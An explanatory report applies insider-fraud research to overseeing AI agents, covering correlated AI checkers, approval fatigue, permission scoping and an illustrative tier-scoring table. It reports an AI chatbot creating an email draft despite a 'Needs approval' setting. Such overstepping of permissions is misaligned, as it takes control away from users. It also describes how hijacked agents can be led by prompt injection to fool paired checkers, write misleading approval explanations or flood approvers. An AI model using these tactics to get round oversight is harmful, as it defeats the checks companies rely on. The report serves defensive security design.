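Collusion occurred in 49% of the cases in ACFE's fraud study but only 16% of those studied by Cummings and colleagues, and only one of their cases involved a second insider. Second insiders may have been rare because employees seldom risk asking a colleague to help them steal, which would make separation of duties very effective. Or many of the victims may never have separated duties, so the thief didn't need help. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

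Overall, the evidence supports separation of duties but doesn't show how much fraud it prevents. Separation works only if nobody can waive it. In ACFE's survey, the main weakness behind 19% of the frauds was that someone overrode an existing control.

### Which findings apply to AI agents?

Fraud investigators often explain a crime by three conditions: pressure (such as debt), opportunity, and a way for the person to justify the crime to themselves. An attacker who hijacks an AI agent already has a motive and needs the agent only for the opportunity. Findings about human insiders' opportunities should therefore apply to agents much better than findings about their motives.

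The most useful finding is that the harm insiders can do depends heavily on what their position allows them to do. An accountant who can both create suppliers and pay them can send money to a fake supplier, and so can an AI agent with the same permissions. Human insiders can also do a lot of damage through ordinary, authorised actions.

Another problem that human insiders and AI agents share is access that stays active after they leave. In the sabotage study, 59% of the perpetrators were former employees or contractors. In 26% of all the cases, the insider could attack after leaving because the employer had not disabled their access. A company that retires an agent but leaves its tokens active creates the same opening for anyone who has copied them. Revoking access is easy to get wrong even in an emergency, as when Cline deleted the wrong publishing key.

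Warning signs in a person's behaviour are much less useful for detecting a hijacked AI agent. In ACFE's survey, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one such sign, most often living beyond their means. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. When an agent is hijacked, the money goes to a stranger, so coworkers can't notice the spending. Companies would have to rely more on audits and monitoring software, yet software detected only 6% of the frauds studied by Cummings and colleagues. Monitoring has probably improved since 2012, but it would need to be much better than it was then to replace observant coworkers.

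Deterrence is also weaker with agents. Organisations that used surprise audits had median losses 50% lower than those that didn't, and their frauds lasted half as long. Some of that difference may come from employees who didn't steal because they feared getting caught. That fear doesn't deter an agent, and it may do little to deter an attacker abroad. Surprise audits of an agent could still find a theft sooner, but they probably wouldn't reduce losses as much. They may also come too late, since an attacker with Drift's tokens copied Cloudflare's support cases in minutes, whereas the median fraud in the survey lasted 12 months.

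Agents do have some advantages over people. They have no debts and can't take a bribe, and a company can test one on thousands of false invoices before giving it access to real money. A company can also reduce an agent's permissions without the risk of retaliation it would face from a human administrator. Revenge was a motive in 84% of the sabotage cases, and events such as dismissal or demotion often triggered the attack.

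The questions the government uses to grade positions mostly apply to AI too, because they are about the position rather than the person in it. But the five factors on the Marine Corps form do not include exposure to outsiders, so an assessment of an AI position needs to add it.

Separation of duties is also weaker between copies of an agent than between human staff. A second copy has nearly the same blind spots as the first, whereas a second accountant would have different habits and different blind spots.

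### When two AI checkers count as little more than one

Suppose two people check every invoice, and an attacker's false invoice fools each of them 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. In general, the chance of fooling both is

> p × r

where p is the chance of fooling the first checker and r is the chance of fooling the second when the first has already been fooled. With independent checkers, r is just 5%. If both checkers run on the same model and read the same text, r could be close to 100%, and the joint rate would then approach 5%.

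Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injection contest gives some idea of the correlation, r, for real models, because the researchers replayed successful attacks on the same model and on others. The table applies the replayed attacks' success rates to two checkers that are each fooled 5% of the time. An r of 0 means the checkers' mistakes are independent, and an r of 1 means they always fail together.

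| Pair of checkers | r | Correlation | Both fooled, per 10,000 false invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0 | 25 |
| Different models, lowest measured rate | 44% | 0.41 | 220 |
| Same model, half of repeats succeed | 50% | 0.47 | 250 |
| Different models, highest measured rate | 81% | 0.80 | 405 |
| Same model, always the same answer | 100% | 1 | 500 |

Even at the lowest measured rate, nearly nine times as many false invoices get through as would with independent checkers. Using another developer's model as the second checker helps less than a company might hope. In the worst case, it stops only 19% of the invoices that fooled the first model.

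These rates are rough guides. The contest tested agents doing a task, and a model told to look for fraud might be more suspicious. The rates also depend on which models are used. A strong second checker can stop many attacks designed for a weak first one, as Opus 4.5 did with attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL. But an attacker who knows about both checkers can keep revising the invoice until it fools both, which would raise r.

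Human checkers aren't fully independent either. Two clerks who read the same convincing letter about new bank details may both believe it. As with the agents that approve procurement, a second check helps most when it uses different records from the first.

A company can measure the problem by sending the same test attacks to both checkers and counting how often both fail, which testing each one separately would not reveal. Suppose each checker misses 50 out of 1,000 false invoices. If their errors are independent, both should miss the same invoice only two or three times. If both miss the same 40, the second checker stops only 10 of the 50 that got past the first.

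## How much oversight should a deployment's permissions bring?

A second checker may add little protection, so a company can't set the right level of oversight just by counting approvals. The four main approaches are to keep agents away from dangerous work, set oversight for each action by its stakes, set oversight for the whole deployment by its reach, and shrink the agent's permissions until it needs less oversight.

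### Four ways to set the level

The six cyber agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate take the most cautious view. They advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Their best argument is that nobody can yet test agents reliably. Small changes in wording can alter test results, and tests only partly reproduce real conditions. An agent that never had a dangerous permission can't misuse it, even if the tests were wrong. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value work.

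Low-risk tasks can be hard to recognise. An agent that resets forgotten passwords could pass as low-risk because the work is dull and repetitive, even though it gives the agent a path to the finance director's account. Teleport's survey of infrastructure leaders also found that many companies have gone well beyond this advice.

For riskier work, the same guidance bases approval on the stakes of each action. Several agents should approve a moderate-stakes action, while a high-stakes action should get "human in the loop approval in addition to multi agent consensus". The agencies don't define moderate or high stakes, and the rule is easy to miss because it appears in a list about managing third-party components.

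Setting oversight by action keeps most of an agent's usefulness. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, so a company could check those and let the rest run. But an attacker can build a serious theft out of steps that each look minor, such as reading a private file and then sending an ordinary email.

Grading the whole deployment deals with that problem, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can combine everything it can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's information and media regulator, IMDA, describes a version of this approach used by MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees. MSD places each agent on one of five levels according to factors such as its permissions, the data it can see and how closely people supervise it. Agents at low levels get a quick review, while those at the highest may need an architecture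 review and testing. MSD also confines suppliers' agents to their own products by default. Grading a whole deployment has a drawback, because one dangerous permission can bring heavy oversight to hundreds of harmless actions.

The remaining answer is to remove permissions that the agent doesn't need, and there are usually many. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. In their own example, a coding agent asked to summarise the open issues in one project needs two read-only tools. A common type of GitHub token would give it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and let it use them in every project its user can access.

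Terminal 3, a company that sells data privacy technology, applies this idea to its own payroll agent, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the HR director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the expense limits and the maximum total payment. The agent works with reference numbers instead of salaries and bank details, which stay inside sealed hardware. An attacker who hijacked the agent would have no bank details to steal, but could still try to get a false expense claim accepted.

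These approaches work best together. A company should first remove permissions the agent doesn't need, then decide how thoroughly to test and monitor it based on what it can still access. Grading by action is most useful after that, for choosing the few steps that must wait for someone's approval.

### What regulators grade by

The European Union's AI Act grades many systems by their use. Its high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The obligations for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

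A help-desk agent that resets passwords does not clearly fall under any of these uses, even if it can open an administrator's account. Deploying it at a water company would probably not change that. Some systems count as high-risk because they are "safety components", but the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), limits that term to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It specifically excludes systems intended only for user assistance, service efficiency or automation. The supplier decides the intended purpose, which may not reflect what an attacker could do with the agent.

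The list makes more sense as protection for the public. A program that scores CVs may have few permissions worth stealing, yet it could treat thousands of applicants unfairly. A company that used the Act to rank its agents by their value to attackers would put that program above the help desk, but the Act was not written for that.

IMDA's framework comes closer to a security ranking. Its risk factors include the agent's access to sensitive data, what it can change, whether anyone can reverse the change, its exposure to outside systems, and how many business processes it supports. The framework gives no method for combining these factors and has no separate factor for the accounts an agent can open. But IMDA advises companies to trace how untrusted data could move through the whole system, which should reveal some of the paths to those accounts.

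An IMDA case study shows how easily a company can underrate the risk of an AI help desk. Dayos, which automates office work, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Password resets and access requests fell into the lowest of three tiers, which covers 60% of tickets. In that tier, the agent proposes an action, the person who made the request confirms it, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks, with no engineer involved.

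A password reset is easy to undo, but undoing it doesn't reverse what an intruder has already read or sent. An impostor would confirm their own request, as Costello did at ServiceNow, and an audit two weeks later would come too late to stop them. Dayos may have other safeguards, such as identity checks or limits on which accounts the agent can reset, but the case study doesn't mention any. Dayos does keep the agent away from security changes and permission modifications, which it puts in its top tier.

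IMDA and the six agencies, which include CISA and the National Security Agency from the US, want every agent to have its own verifiable identity. The agencies would deny access to any agent or key missing from a central register. IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That rule would have stopped the insider who had the patching agent erase firewall logs. But it fits a help desk badly, because someone who is locked out needs the agent to do what they can't.

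### Do people read what they approve?

Human approval is the usual safeguard for dangerous actions, but it works only if the approver pays attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

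Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model classifies each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%).

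Adding the human check to the automated one would have stopped only six more commands, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had no systems of their own at risk, so a finance manager responsible for real payments might read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

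*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving an AI assistant permission. The 113 participants, who had no software background, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

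| How people gave permission | Average requests seen | Share of unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 10 | 46% |
| Standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" | 10.9 | 67% |

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, so each one that went ahead had been approved. People in the third group could have banned whole categories of action, such as spending money, but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

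Some participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass, so these approvals may not all be mistakes. The study also recruited more people for the third group without random assignment. Still, the people who saw fewer requests were no stricter, which suggests that companies can't fix approval just by asking less often. But eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and Anthropic's testers did get worse over longer sessions.

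The content of an approval request probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A user who approves a command to run a setup script, for example, also approves any code hidden in the script.

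People seem to engage more when they can see the purpose of the work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual requests, although many of those rejections may be about quality rather than safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stating in each request whether the action can be undone. It also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a company shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the agent should have more freedom.

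In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) looked for better designs among 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. They identified three common aims: low effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None of the 21 fully achieved all three. Five combined low effort with consistent enforcement, and two combined it with precisely defined rules. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

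They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These mostly offered users a choice between constant approval requests and automatic review by a model they could barely inspect or control. In one test, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the user had set that permission to "Needs approval". Companies should therefore test what an approval setting does before relying on it.

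### Controls that need less attention

Permissions can expire when a job ends. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends expiring permissions in place of long-lived keys, and says high-impact actions should need a credential issued just in time. Suppose a help-desk agent handles 30 password resets a day and each takes two minutes. If the agent can reset passwords only while working on a ticket, it has that power for one hour in 24, and a thief who copies its token will usually find it has expired.

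This protects much less against prompt injection or an impostor, because the malicious ticket arrives while the permission is active. It helps more if the credential works only for the account named on the ticket, but somebody still has to check that the person asking owns that account. Short lifetimes also do little against thefts that take only minutes, as at Cloudflare.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible system, in which an agent starts with few permissions and borrows others for a limited time, drawing on a budget that gradually refills. Powerful permissions use more of the budget, repeated requests use increasing amounts, and some combinations are always forbidden. In a simulated attack, a hijacked coding agent asks for access to one private project after another. It gets read access to eight before the budget runs out, but the ban on publishing after reading private data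 keeps their contents from leaking. Nobody has yet tested whether this works with real agents. Parkinson and colleagues also point out that a time limit doesn't prevent a quick leak, so they would forbid irreversible actions or require approval each time.

The delays suggested earlier for payments and account recovery also suit deletions. They give the affected person time to object, which may be more useful than a rushed decision by an approver who knows nothing about the case. Delays don't help against an agent that quietly reads confidential files, unless the company also delays sending the files out.

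Logs that the agent can't edit mainly shorten the time an attacker has. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends several monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with the logs. A mismatch is a useful warning sign, but there may be none if a hijacked agent openly reports a payment it treats as legitimate.

Before launch, companies can test the agent's controls. IMDA advises checking that an agent asks for approval when it should, and attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. Companies can also test their approvers by occasionally putting a fake dangerous request in their queue. The six agencies recommend starting with limited access and adding more only after further evaluation. Companies need to repeat these tests whenever the agent gains a permission, since the earlier results came from an agent with less access.

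### A tier table built from five facts

An oversight tier is the level of approval, monitoring and testing that a deployment must have before it runs. The scheme below is an illustration with invented thresholds. It resembles the forms that governments use to grade job positions, but adds exposure as a factor.

| Fact | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single action | Reads or drafts routine material | Changes one record, or pays up to $50,000 | Pays more, grants administrator rights, leaks top secrets, destroys backups or endangers people |
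| Reach | Opens no other account | Opens ordinary staff accounts | Opens an administrator's or payment approver's account, or other companies' systems |
| Reversibility of the final harm | The company can undo it the same day | The company can undo part of it | The company can undo almost none of it |
| Exposure | A few named staff can send it text | Any employee can | Outsiders can |
| Dependants | People check everything it produces | One team or system relies on it unchecked | Many teams or companies rely on it unchecked |

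An agent with 0 to 3 points goes into Tier 1, one with 4 to 6 into Tier 2, and one with 7 or more into Tier 3. An agent that scores two points for either its worst action or its reach also goes into Tier 3, whatever its total. Without this exception, an agent that could poison a town's water might score only 5 and be placed in Tier 2 because few people can contact it.

Reversibility refers to the harm that the agent's action eventually leads to, not to the action itself. A password reset can therefore be harmful even though someone can reset the password again.

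The next table applies the scheme to the two agents from the earlier invented example, where an attempt on the help-desk agent was worth 12 times as much as one on the payment agent. The assumptions are that the payment agent reads suppliers' emails and the help-desk agent takes messages from people who are locked out. The last column shows the help-desk agent after the company removes its permission to reset administrators' and payment approvers' passwords.

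| Fact | Payment agent | Help-desk agent | Help-desk agent, one permission removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reach | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reversibility of the final harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exposure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dependants | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Tier | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the company left reach out of the score, the two agents would tie on 5 points. Removing the permission moves the help-desk agent down a tier and closes the direct route to the $2 million. The agent can still handle most forgotten passwords. The company should then check the permission graph again. If an ordinary employee's account can reset the approver's password, the agent still has a route to the money and belongs in Tier 3.

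A new permission can increase the oversight a deployment needs. If the payment agent could also edit suppliers' bank details, a single change could divert months of payments worth far more than $50,000. The agent would then move to Tier 3, even though its payment limit stayed the same.

| Oversight | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | Ordinary software tests | Repeated attempts to hijack the agent | An outside team attacks the agent, the accounts it opens and its approvers |
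| Approval | None | A delay and a warning to the person affected, for unusual actions | An independent automated check and a named person, for each dangerous action |
| Permissions | Reviewed every year | Expire when the job ends | Cover one action and expire within minutes |
| Monitoring | Monthly sample | Daily review of logs that the agent can't change | Live alerts, with someone available to shut the agent down |

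The six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk work would rule out much of Tier 2 and nearly all of Tier 3. A company that ignores this advice still has a list of the oversight its agents should have.

The scores are judgements, and the team that wants to launch an agent has a reason to keep them low, so someone outside the team should check them. The dollar threshold also needs adjusting, because $50,000 could ruin a small shop but would hardly matter to a large bank.

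### What oversight costs

Suppose the company gets 200 password reset requests a day, three of them for administrators or payment approvers. If a person spent two minutes approving each one, the work would take nearly seven hours. If the agent handled the 197 ordinary requests and a person spent ten minutes on each of the other three, that person's work would take half an hour. They would have time to call the account's owner back on a known number and, with only three requests a day, would be less likely to approve them out of habit.

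A company that puts every agent in Tier 3 would lose much of the savings from automation. Dayos says that replacing its old ticketing system with an agent cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year. Requiring too much oversight can also result in very little actual oversight, because staff might look for ways around the controls. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's command-line users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, according to Anthropic.

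Strict rules on combinations can also block honest work. Under Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, an agent that has read both strangers' text and private data can't publish anything in the same session. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project would need an exception from the owner or a separate, trusted way to transfer it.

Filtering what goes into an agent can also take a lot of work. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's case studies, has employees check outsiders' messages before they reach its public agent. The check reduces exposure, but it would defeat the purpose of a busy customer service agent. The company expects to drop it as the agent improves.

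### Approvers become targets

When an agent needs approval to act, an attacker has a reason to target the approver. If a manager approves payments for 20 agents, an attacker who takes over the manager's account could approve payments for all 20, so the account needs at least as much protection as the most powerful of those agents. The permission graph should include approvers, with an arrow from each one to every agent whose actions they can approve.

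An attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to get a request approved without the manager's password. Parkinson and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent could make its requests look routine. If the agent also writes the explanation that the approver reads, the attacker controls both the request and the reasons given for approving it. The researchers recommend building the explanation from facts held by the system that issues permissions, such as the original task and the access requested. At the wholesaler, the approver would then see that an invoice job included a request to change a supplier's bank account, whatever reason the agent gave.

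The attacker could also flood the queue with requests and hope a tired approver misses the harmful one. Grouping related requests would help, because 22 requests for private files during one small job look stranger together than separately. IMDA suggests measuring how quickly approvers respond and how often they reject or change an agent's proposals, and looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. A low rejection rate could just mean the agent works well, so sending approvers fake dangerous requests is a better test of their attention.

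IMDA also recommends denying actions by default when approvers are unavailable. This stops a thief from exploiting a manager's absence, but it lets a saboteur halt legitimate work by overwhelming the approvers. Companies that can't tolerate such a stoppage need a trained deputy with a separate account. The deputy is also a target and needs the same protection as the main approver, even if they approve only a few requests a year.
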